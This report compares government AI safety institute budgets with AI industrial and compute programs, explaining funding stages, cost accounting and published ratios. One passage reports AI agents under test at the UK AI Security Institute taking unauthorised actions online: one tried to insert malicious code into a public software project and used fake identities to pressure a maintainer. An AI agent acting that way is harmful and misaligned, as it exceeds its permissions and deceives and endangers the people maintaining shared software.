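# AI safety institute budgets compared with national AI industrial and compute programs

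## What safety institutes and AI industrial programs are, and how governments pay for them

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one, under various names. Most of those governments also run an AI industrial program, which is a plan to expand AI, computing or chip capacity through grants, loans, tax credits, purchases or investment. The industrial program is usually far larger, and commentators often compare the two sums to argue that governments neglect safety. How informative that comparison is depends on what each sum pays for and whether the money is available or only promised.

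### What a safety institute does

Safety institutes mostly test AI models. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do and how it behaves in situations that could turn dangerous. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the founding paper of the body that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It lists four subjects for the first tests: whether a model helps people commit cyberattacks or obtain weapons, what harm it does to society through manipulation or bias, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. Ministers gave two reasons for testing inside government. Companies were running most such tests on their own models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch national security also need secret knowledge that only a state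 holds.

Evaluators first decide what question a test should answer, then choose or build tasks that help answer it. They try to get the model to perform as well as it can, since a weak attempt would understate the danger. They score the results against fixed criteria and check the logs for faults in the test. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the first joint guidance on these steps, which institutes from several countries agreed in 2026.

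Testers often lower a model's safeguards and give it tools and open internet access, because ordinary conditions would hide some capabilities (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while under test at AISI. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. An institute therefore needs money for secure computing and supervision as well as for researchers, who are expensive. Public bodies compete with generously funded AI companies for engineers (Variengien and Martinet 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*).

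Institutes also do research, write standards and advise governments. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that evaluations were central to all three, though their other work differed. The British institute was researching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The US institute had drafted guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. The Japanese institute planned to use tests from partners abroad and had said it would do no research and development of its own. Adapting existing tests takes less money than developing new ones, so a small budget may reflect a narrow task.

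Almost no safety institute can order a company to do anything. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that three years later the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China and identifies evaluation bodies in eleven. Of these, only the European Commission's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act, can act on what it finds. With more money, the other ten could hire more testers and buy more computers, but they would still have no right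 to see a model before release.

### How the type spread

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and that had both industrial and safety aims. When the taskforce became the institute that November, it kept its safety research and evaluations. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One team had therefore served both purposes for about half a year, although commentators now set them against each other.

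The US announced its institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented this as a commitment to launch a network, but the signatories declared only a "shared ambition to develop" one. They did not need a working institute to sign. Variengien and Martinet noted that summer that France, Italy, Germany and Australia had yet to announce a dedicated body.

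The network's first meeting was set for San Francisco that November. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* dates the network's establishment to November 2024, six months after the launch the government had advertised in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, among the initial members, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In 2026 the members were still the original nine countries and the EU.

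### Where an institute sits in government

Safety institutes take three forms, and an institute's form determines whether anyone can find its funding. People usually look for a budget line, which is the sum a budget document assigns by name to one body or purpose.

AISI is the clearest example of a new research body. It is a directorate of the science department with its own staff and program of work, so ministers can state its budget.

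Other governments placed a unit inside an existing standards agency or regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks as testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write standards, assessing foreign systems and defending American interests in international standard-setting. Only some of these tasks are safety work in the British sense. Japan's institute sits in an agency that promotes information technology, and the EU's AI Office has a safety unit within a much larger regulator. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In all these cases the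 host may cover offices, lawyers and payroll from its general budget, which makes the unit look cheaper than it is.

France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, as a network of existing agencies. It joins the state's cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, the national testing laboratory and a centre of expertise on digital regulation without a new legal structure, according to Campus France. Staff at the four bodies can work on AI safety every day while the institute itself has no budget line. Germany's new institute is somewhat similar. Its core consists of two agencies, one for information security and one for telecommunications and other networks, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

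Mandates also vary. Wählisch describes an argument in Germany between the digital industry association Bitkom, which wants a laboratory that studies only threats from the most capable models, and researchers who would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Two countries could therefore spend the same amount on "AI safety" but fund quite different work.

### What industrial programs buy

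Schwab and colleagues observe that much national AI policy aims to secure a share of the technology's benefits through access to computing, skills, local-language capability and industrial strategy. They add that for many governments this is the more pressing part of AI policy.

Chip factories are the most expensive. A plant for advanced processors takes years to build, and a government that wants one in its own country typically pays part of the construction cost, while the plant's owner pays the rest. Many such plants also make chips for cars, phones or weapons, so a chip subsidy is often only partly AI spending.

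Governments also support compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A state can buy a supercomputer and give researchers time on it, as the UK did with Isambard-AI. It can also encourage companies to build data centres at their own expense by offering land, quicker planning decisions, a grid connection or tax relief. These incentives may be valuable to a company but barely show in a government's budget.

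Governments also lend to AI and chip firms or buy their shares. They pay for adoption and skills too, through trials in hospitals, advice for small businesses, university places and retraining for workers.

Some of this money also supports safety. A public supercomputer can run safety experiments as well as commercial ones, and Variengien and Martinet mention a UK-Canada partnership that included sharing computing resources for safety research. The costs also differ in timing, because a factory subsidy ends once the factory is built, while an institute has to pay its staff every year.

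### From announcement to payment

Public money passes through several stages before it reaches a laboratory or building site, and news reports can quote a figure from any of them. The first stage is usually a speech or press release that gives a total for the program. This announced total often covers several years. It may also include mobilised investment, which is private or other outside money that officials expect a public contribution to attract. The public share is the part that the government itself pays or puts at risk.

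A government proposes spending to its legislature. In the US, the president sends Congress a budget request every year, which Congress can disregard. A law called an authorization permits spending on a program up to a limit, but the money comes from a separate law called an appropriation, usually for one year at a time. A program can have a large authorization for years and receive only a fraction of that amount, or nothing.

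In the UK, the Treasury sets departments' spending limits for several years at once in a spending review, but Parliament still votes the money annually. The EU has a seven-year financial framework. Its annual budgets separate commitments (the legal promises that EU bodies may enter into that year) from payments (the cash they expect to pay out).

Even money that a legislature has approved can remain unspent. An agency must choose a recipient and sign an award, and for a large project it then pays in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. The company gets its payments later if it delays construction, and may never get them if it cancels. An institute spends its money largely on salaries, computing bills and grants to researchers, most of which fall due fairly soon. At any given time, the institute has therefore probably spent a larger share of its money than the chip program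 has.

This report labels each figure by its stage. A figure is announced when a government has stated it publicly, proposed when it appears in a budget request or a bill, enacted when a legislature has passed it into law, and spent when the money has been paid out. An award falls between enacted and spent. The label "enacted" can mislead for a US authorization, because the law permits funding but does not provide it.

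Governments can change a programme's budget after announcing it, and can open an institute before settling its funding. In November 2021, France announced the second phase of its national AI strategy, which covered 2023 to 2025 and aimed to spread AI through the economy. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, found that the phase's priorities, budget and timetable then shifted considerably, as public finances tightened and ministers moved money towards generative AI. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its safety institute and opened it in Berlin at the end of August. In October the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or finances (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026).

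### What each form of support costs the state

When a government supports a company that is building a data centre, the loss to taxpayers depends on the form of the support. The examples below assume support of 100 million, in any currency, a government borrowing rate of 4% a year, and a 5% chance that the company fails within the year and repays nothing.

| Form | What the state does | Cost to the state |
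|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives the company 100 million | 100 million |
| Loan | Lends 100 million for one year at 2% | About 6.8 million on average |
| Guarantee | Promises to repay a bank's one-year loan of 100 million if the company fails | About 4.8 million on average, less any fee |
| Tax credit | Lets the company deduct 25% of a 400 million investment from its tax bill | 100 million in lost revenue |
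| Equity stake | Buys shares for 100 million | 100 million, less whatever the shares return |

The loan figure is the amount lent minus what the expected repayment is worth today. The state lends 100 million and has a 95% chance of getting back 102 million in a year, which averages 96.9 million. Discounted at 4%, that is worth about 93.2 million now, so the state loses 6.8 million. A longer loan to a riskier company would cost much more. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the US budget records an estimate of this kind for federal loans and guarantees, though a press release will normally give the full 100 million.

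When a government guarantees a loan, it pays nothing at first, and in most years it pays nothing at all. If the borrower defaults, the government has to pay all at once, so the average cost does not show the small chance of losing the whole 100 million.

The cost of tax credits is the hardest to predict. The legislature sets a rate, and unless it also caps the total, the cost depends on how much companies decide to build. No agency signs an award, and the cost appears as forgone tax revenue, often in a separate table of the budget documents or as an estimate that officials revise later.

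An equity stake can turn a profit or become worthless. European accounting rules generally treat shares that a government buys on commercial terms as a swap of cash for an asset of equal value, so spending 100 million on them does not change the deficit on the day of purchase. For an ordinary purchase, such as a supercomputer, the government pays the full price but owns the machine afterwards.

A single industrial program may use all of these forms, and its announced total may add them together. Safety institutes get nearly all their money as direct funding, which, like a grant, costs the state the full amount. A ratio of an institute's budget to a program's announced total can therefore compare money the state will not get back with loans it expects to be repaid.

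## The comparisons commentators have published

Most published comparisons are between one country's safety institute and another's. Some compare an institute with private investment in AI or with the agency that hosts it, and only a few include an industrial program. Commentators mostly agree that the institutes have little money, but they disagree about how little, partly because they compare sums that cover different periods.

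### The first comparisons, from 2024

Four organisations published comparisons in 2024, when most institutes were less than a year old. OMFIF, a think tank that works with central banks, published *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* in June. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, published *The global AI safety institute network, explained* in September. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reused that paper's figures the same month in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, included its own comparison in its autumn paper on the institutes' international network.

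| Source | Figures | Period covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMFIF, June 2024 | US $10 million; UK £100 million; Canada C$50 million; Japan undisclosed | None given | Institutes share a goal but differ in focus |
| Centre for Future Generations, September 2024 | UK £100 million; US $10 million; EU €46.5 million; Canada C$50 million; Singapore S$50 million | US: 2024/25. Canada: five years. Others: initial or set-up money | Large gaps in funding may affect the institutes' influence and abilities |
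| Center for AI Policy, 23 September 2024 | The same institute totals in dollars, beside private investment in AI | US: 2024/25. EU: five years, assumed | US spending on safety does not match its investment in AI |
| CSIS, autumn 2024 | Most institutes about $10 million; UK about £50 million | One year | Institutes have similar funding, with the UK as an exception |

Congress had enacted the American $10 million. The other sums are announced ones, apart from the £50 million, which CSIS attributed to unnamed sources.

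The Centre for Future Generations and CSIS reached opposite conclusions within weeks of each other, mainly because the Centre listed the total each government had announced, while CSIS compared yearly budgets. OMFIF converted the British £100 million to $127 million in June 2024, nearly 13 times the American budget. CSIS's figure for Britain, £50 million a year, was worth $65 million that autumn, or 6.5 times the American budget. Canada's total of C$50 million, about $36 million, is more than three times the American budget, but it covers five years, and the yearly amount of about $7 million is less than the American budget.

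The Centre for Future Generations also summarised British funding as £100 million "secured until 2030", which reads like a total for the whole period. It explains further down that £100 million was the initial investment and that the government had promised to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Treating the £100 million as the total for the seven years from 2023 would give about £14 million a year, less than a third of CSIS's estimate.

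The Center for AI Policy used the totals to argue that the US had committed less to its institute than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore. It granted that yearly figures would move the US up to the middle of the ranking, but some of those figures were guesses. The EU had not said what period its €46.5 million covered, so the group assumed five years, which gives €9.3 million a year. A two-year period would give about €23 million a year. Singapore's S$50 million was a 2022 grant to the university centre that later took on the institute's role, and the Centre for Future Generations did not know how much of it remained.

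The Center for AI Policy then compared public money for safety with private investment in AI, which is far higher in the US than in any other country with an institute. The comparison leaves out whatever companies spend on safety themselves. Most public AI spending looks small next to private investment. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 3% of the $109 billion the private sector invested in AI in 2024. The comparison still has some value, since the models that institutes test come from private companies, and more investment probably means more to test.

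The Center for AI Policy had made a similar argument earlier in 2024, in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*. It wrote that $65 million for the Commerce Department "pales in comparison" to the billions going into AI development. The sum was only a White House proposal, and the department was to use it to promote AI as well as to make it safer.

### The US centre at one-eighth of its British counterpart

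American writers now often compare CAISI with Britain's AISI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo with figures from mid-2025, put CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of AISI's. It listed $10 million a year for CAISI and £100 million (about $125 million) for AISI, but the British sum was initial funding rather than a yearly budget.

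The most recent comparison is from the Associated Press, which reported on 8 November 2026 that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gave no British figure, but the ratio implies about $80 million. That is about £60 million at the rate used in late October 2026 by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million. The AI Security Institute gives a slightly higher figure of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million.

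The American figure varies too. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026. The president's budget request for 2027 proposes adding $16 million to a base of $11 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

| American figure | AISI at £60 million ($80 million) | AISI at £66 million ($89 million) |
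|---|---|---|
| $10 million, enacted for 2026 | 8.1 times as large | 8.9 times |
| $11 million, base in the 2027 request | 7.3 times | 8.1 times |
| $15 million, with the loan | 5.4 times | 5.9 times |
| $27 million, proposed for 2027 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |

The Associated Press's fraction is therefore reasonably accurate. Using AISI's own figure changes it to one-ninth, and combining that figure with the $11 million base changes it back to one-eighth. Counting the loan changes the fraction more, as would the proposed increase if Congress enacted it.

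None of these figures includes the additional £120 million the British government announced for AISI in October 2026. If that money were spread evenly over three years and added to its existing £66 million a year, AISI would have £106 million a year, about 14 times CAISI's appropriation. AISI also has priority access to compute, which cash budget comparisons leave out.

IFP also adjusted for the size of each government, calculating that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of its budget as the UK does. That figure looks too high. It is nearly ten times AISI's $89 million, but US federal spending (roughly $7 trillion a year) is only about four times total British public spending (some £1.3 trillion), which implies around $360 million. IFP may have used a larger figure for AISI or a narrower definition of the British budget.

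### Comparisons that name an industrial program

Campaigns for more safety funding often leave out industrial programs. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) compared the US institute with its host, NIST. It pointed out that NIST had received $10 million to set up the institute in fiscal year 2024 while its overall budget fell by more than 10%, which left it struggling to repair its buildings. On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They cited enacted funding of $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for its AI work, of which $10 million was for CAISI. They asked for more, arguing that testing and standards help American companies compete, and did not say that industrial programs received too much.

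Canada offers the most direct comparisons, because its government announced funding for its safety institute together with funding for compute and industry. In April 2024, the law professor Michael Geist listed the sums in a new federal AI plan: C$2 billion for compute and C$50 million for a safety institute, a ratio of 40 to 1 (Geist 2024, *AI Spending is Not an AI Strategy*). The plan also included C$200 million for AI start-ups, C$100 million for adoption and C$50 million for skills training, so the institute's share was about 2% of the total. Swensrude (2026) reported a similar share two years later in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, with C$50 million for the institute in a strategy worth C$2.3 billion. Geist criticized the government for announcing spending while avoiding the difficult questions about how to govern AI. Neither writer used the ratio to argue that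 the institute needed more money.

In the US, the size of the gap depends on which announcement a writer uses. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, compares NIST's $55 million for AI with $293 million for the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to apply AI to science. It concludes that the Genesis money "dwarfs" NIST's, although NIST's may have more effect. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported in April that agencies leading the government's AI work faced large budget cuts at the same time. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave a much larger total, covering commitments by more than 15 agencies. CAISI's $10 million is about 3.4% of the April figure and less than 0.2% of the July figure.

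The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when President Trump launched it in November 2025, according to Scientific American. Its money is for research awards, datasets and research facilities, so a comparison with it is as much about science funding as about industrial policy.

British commentators have described the balance without calculating a ratio. RUSI, a defence think tank, judged in *Shifting the UK's AI Focus* that safety and security no longer featured prominently in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The government later allocated about £2 billion to AI over four years, much of it to carry out that plan and about half for compute, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025).

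In October 2026, a comparison based on a new British funding package showed security receiving the larger share, unlike the earlier comparisons. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described about £600 million, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the listed items and found that four security programs would receive £415 million of the £621 million, or two-thirds. The £415 million matches the sum of £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defence programs and £120 million for AISI.

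The two-thirds figure describes that package fairly, but it is a poor guide to British AI spending in general because it leaves out the previous year's £2 billion. It also relies on a broad definition of security. The largest biosecurity item is £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which is different from testing whether an AI model is dangerous.

### The argument that safety is underfunded

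Commentators usually point out that an institute's budget is tiny beside the government's industrial program. They treat the budget as a measure of how much the government does about safety, and conclude that it does too little. The comparison alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a small effort may still be large enough. Most commentators also rely on the assumption, usually unstated, that spending on safety should keep pace with spending on AI. The Center for AI Policy came close to stating it when it complained that safety spending did not match AI spending.

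Few people deny that the budgets are small, but an institute's budget is an imperfect measure of its government's effort. Governments also pay for related work elsewhere, as the British package shows, and institutes with similar budgets can achieve quite different things. The Centre for Future Generations, which stressed gaps in funding, also gave a good example of such a difference. The US institute hired a well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety within 74 days of appointing its first leader. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million, but after more than 104 days it still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The Centre argued that the AI Office was not really a safety institute.

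A bigger budget also would not give AI safety institutes the legal powers that almost all of them lack. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the AI news site Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but said that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies had a legal duty to listen to them. CAISI had apparently tested one frontier model days before it went offline in 2026, with little influence on what happened. The Associated Press found other problems that more money alone would not fix: the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun reporting informally to a White House office. AISI has far more money, yet Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, still asked whether it was fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

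Geist made a broader version of this objection, writing that AI spending was not an AI strategy. On this view, a country could double its institute's budget and still have no rules for AI companies. One reply, from IFP's case for CAISI, is that lawmakers cannot write sensible rules if they do not know what models can do, and companies keep much of that knowledge to themselves. The two positions are compatible, and the Federation of American Scientists asked for both a larger budget and a White House study of whether the centre needs new legal powers, such as a right of access to models. However, if the main obstacle is a lack of legal authority, extra money would help less than the ratio suggests.

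The assumption that safety budgets should grow in proportion to AI spending is harder to defend. Testing a model takes much less compute than training it, and the cost of testing does not automatically rise when a government subsidises another data centre. The Federation of American Scientists cited an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. IFP notes that many tests can run for years once built, which also weakens the link between spending on AI and the cost of checking it. But it regards testing for hidden backdoors as an open research problem that could absorb many more staff before returns diminished.

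A gap between two budgets can also mean that the larger one is too big. The Audit's *When AI investments make no sense*, a Canadian blog post, lists the C$2 billion for compute and the C$50 million for the institute, but it questions the industrial spending, asking whether Canada can realistically compete in AI infrastructure and whether it should want to. Cutting the compute program would narrow the gap but would not fund any additional safety testing.

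Others reject the aim of spending more on safety. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration then targeted the US institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff, and that innovation, national security and competition were driving its AI policy. Someone with those priorities would think a government should spend far more on its industrial program than on its safety institute.

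One reply is that safety work helps the industry. CSIS compared it to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster than they would otherwise dare, and quoted the US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, as saying that safety leads to trust, which leads to adoption. Support for CAISI has also come from the political right. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asks Congress to increase the centre's funding so that the government can anticipate technical changes. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. These writers want a stronger centre mainly for national security and good government, and can argue for it without comparing its budget with industrial spending.

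A better way to judge whether a budget is too small is to estimate what the institute's tasks would cost. IFP did this for CAISI in 2026 by listing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre, and estimating the staff each would need, at about $350,000 a year per technical employee including overheads. It added support staff, outside contracts and compute. It estimated that a centre that ran basic tests and set basic standards would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything on the list would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more ambitious body, with its own highly secure computing facility and a duty to warn the president of emergencies, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

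These estimates come from people who want a larger centre, and they depend on how many staff each task needs, but Congress can at least check them. If IFP's numbers are about right, the $27 million proposed for 2027 would pay for the basic centre but fall $57 million short of the full one.

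## Turning a multi-year announcement into a yearly public figure

An announced total is a forecast of several years of spending by a government and various companies, most of which can still change their plans. A safety institute's appropriation is money that a legislature has already approved for one agency for one year. The ratio of the two therefore compares different periods and different sets of spenders. A few subtractions and a division by the number of years can make the figures comparable if the government has published enough detail.

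### The formula

Yearly public cost = (A − M − F + E − R − S) ÷ Y

Ratio = yearly public cost ÷ the institute's budget for the same year

- A is the announced total.
- M is the private money in it.
- F is the face value of the loans, guarantees and tax credits.
- E is what those loans, guarantees and tax credits will probably cost the state.
- R is money the government had already announced.
- S is any safety money inside the total.
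- Y is the number of years the program covers.

R and S include only the money left after the earlier subtractions. After applying the formula, one still has to match currencies and fiscal years, and replace planned spending with actual spending where accounts exist.

Private money is often the largest item to remove. It makes up most of InvestAI's €200 billion and of the €109 billion that France announced in February 2025. For the EU's 2022 Chips Act package, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) puts the announced investment at €86 billion or more, about half of it from private companies. Member states were to provide €35.3 billion. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, was responsible for only about €4.5 billion, or a twentieth of the total. That €4.5 billion is probably the best starting point for a comparison with the AI Office's resources,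 because the member states' money comes from other budgets.

The expected cost of a loan depends on the interest rate used to value its repayments. Official US budget rules use the government's own low borrowing rate, while the fair-value method uses the higher rates a private lender would charge for the same risk. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, estimated that the federal loans and guarantees issued in 2026 would save the government $12.5 billion by the official method and cost it $52.6 billion at fair value. For 2025, the estimates were costs of $2.4 billion and $65.2 billion, respectively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*, which notes that only the official figure counts in the budget. These sums cover all federal lending, including mortgages and student loans. The choice of method may matter even more for AI, because a slump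 in demand for compute would hurt many borrowers at once. Estimates also change quickly. Officials had revised many of their 2026 projections since that January, according to CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*.

A guarantee's face value can be far above its cost. The EU provided a €26 billion guarantee for the European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), a program launched in 2015 to revive investment after the financial crisis. The European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) reports that claims on the guarantee had reached €309.4 million, about 1.2% of it, by the end of 2023. The final cost is not yet known, since some of the operations may run until 2080. A study for the Commission predicted that the fund would at least break even for the EU budget, but the auditors found that nobody had estimated its effect over its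 whole life.

Removing previously announced money prevents double counting across several announcements. For example, the Commission's €4.5 billion for chips came mainly from two existing EU programs for research and digital technology. Previously announced money should also be removed from the institute's budget, because comparing only new industrial money with an institute's whole budget makes the gap look too small. A comparison of total government spending should keep earlier money in both figures.

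Some plans, such as Canada's in 2024, pay for both industry and safety. The institute's money then appears on both sides of the ratio unless one subtracts it from the plan's total, though the double counting usually has a tiny effect.

Dividing the total by the number of years gives a yearly average, but spending on a factory typically peaks in the middle of construction. It can also be unclear which years to count. EFSI's managers had to approve projects by the end of 2020 and sign contracts by the end of 2022, but the last guarantee may not expire for decades. For guarantees, it makes most sense to count the years in which the government takes on new risk.

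Comparing countries requires converting all the sums at exchange rates from a single stated date, though a ratio between two sums from the same country needs no conversion. Fiscal years also differ, starting in October in the United States, April in Britain and January in France. To match the American fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, one would add half of Britain's 2026–27 budget to half of its 2027–28 budget.

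Using actual spending instead of planned spending can change the yearly figure more than any other adjustment. The EU's Innovation Fund, which uses revenue from emissions allowances to support low-carbon technology, had an estimated budget of €40 billion for 2020 to 2030. The European Court of Auditors found in *Innovation Fund* (2026) that the fund had allocated €11.6 billion to 208 projects but paid them only €331.8 million by June 2025. The planned budget averages about €3.6 billion a year, while the payments average about €60 million, a sixtieth as much. US CHIPS Act subsidies also reached companies well after the government announced them.

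### An invented example

Suppose a country announces a five-year AI program worth 50 billion crowns. Private companies are to provide 30 billion. The government plans 5 billion in grants and purchases, 10 billion in loans, 4 billion in guarantees and 1 billion in tax credits. Its finance ministry expects to lose 10% of the loans and 5% of the guarantees, and thinks companies will claim 800 million of the tax credits. It therefore expects the loans, guarantees and tax credits to cost 2 billion in total, against a face value of 15 billion.

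The grants include 1.75 billion crowns that the government had announced a year earlier. They also include 250 million crowns for a new safety institute, which will get 50 million crowns a year. Both budgets follow the calendar year.

| Step | Program figure | Ratio to the institute's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Take the announced total | 50 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| Remove private money | 20 billion | 400 to 1 |
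| Count loans, guarantees and tax credits at expected cost | 7 billion | 140 to 1 |
| Remove money announced before | 5.25 billion | 105 to 1 |
| Remove the institute's own money | 5 billion | 100 to 1 |
| Divide by five years | 1 billion a year | 20 to 1 |
| Use actual payments in the second year: 450 million for the program, 45 million for the institute | 450 million | 10 to 1 |

So the same program and institute can give a ratio of either 1,000 to 1 or 10 to 1. Dividing by the number of years makes the largest difference here and is also the easiest step, since most announcements give the period they cover.

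The 20 to 1 ratio is useful for describing the government's plan, and the 10 to 1 ratio for describing one early year in which building work was behind schedule. If the delayed projects go ahead, later payments will probably exceed 1 billion a year and push the ratio above 20 to 1. The valuation of the loans matters less in this example. The planned ratio would be 16 to 1 if the ministry expected the loans to cost nothing, and 24 to 1 if it expected to lose 20% of their value.

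A writer could also make the gap look too small by comparing the second year's program payments with the institute's funding for all five years, which would give a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

### What auditors found about mobilised investment

It is hard to establish whether government support brought in the private money, though some people may object to removing that money on the grounds that it did. EU auditors have examined the question in most detail for EFSI, which began with a €16 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €5 billion from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. This protection against losses was meant to let the bank and its subsidiary for small firms provide about €61 billion in finance. Other investors were then expected to bring the total to €315 billion in three years, or 15 times the original contribution.

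The European Court of Auditors' 2019 report, *European Fund for Strategic Investments*, found that the European Investment Bank counted the whole eligible cost of each project as mobilised, regardless of how much of it the fund (EFSI) had brought about. For one infrastructure project, the bank planned to lend 29% of the cost but lent about 9%, while other lenders already involved covered around 80%. The bank still reported the full cost as mobilised, 53 times EFSI's contribution. In another case, the bank put €125 million into eight investment funds but claimed credit for a portfolio of 23, so it reported €3.8 billion mobilised, compared with the auditors' estimate of €1 billion.

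The auditors also surveyed companies and financial institutions that received the money directly. Of 86 respondents, 27 (31%) said they could have financed their project entirely from other sources, and most of those had chosen EFSI because it was cheaper. One gas company said it could have raised the money elsewhere on less favourable terms. The other 59 said they could not have carried out their project without EFSI, or not on the same scale or schedule. The survey counts projects rather than euros, so it does not show that 31% of the investment would have happened anyway.

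The reported investment also depended on what was counted. By June 2018 it was €299 billion for all projects the bank had approved, but €236 billion for signed contracts alone. Only €160 billion of the €236 billion was private, so subtracting everything officials call "mobilised" could remove other public bodies' spending along with the private money.

The EU later expanded the program and raised its target to €500 billion. By the end of 2022 the EIB reported €503 billion. In its 2025 report, the European Court of Auditors estimated that this was €131 billion too high. The largest error, €77.4 billion, came from money that banks and funds had not yet passed on to any company, and another €46.1 billion belonged to other EU programs. Correcting the errors reduces the multiplier from about 16 to about 12.

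Even the corrected total does not show how much investment EFSI caused. The auditors give the example of a €15,000 project that would have gone ahead at a cost of €10,000 without support. EFSI would have added €5,000, but its method counts €15,000. The EIB conceded in its methodology that the fund's effect "cannot be conclusively proven", and the Commission considered a statistical analysis but never carried it out, saying it lacked suitable data.

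In both reports, the auditors found that EFSI had supported substantial investment, and they did not conclude that it had failed. In the 2025 survey, 11 of the 12 equity funds that replied thought the EU's involvement had attracted more investors, although these funds had benefited from the program and had reason to praise it.

EFSI's successor, InvestEU, covers 2021 to 2027, and officials describe its results similarly. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify and strengthen EU innovation and investment* presented a €2.9 billion increase in the guarantee as "unlocking nearly €55 billion" of investment, which implies a multiplier of about 19. The European Investment Bank wrote that the operations it and its subsidiary had approved by mid-2025 were "expected to mobilise" €342 billion. A later statement by the Commission and the bank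 said the program had "already mobilised" €400 billion.

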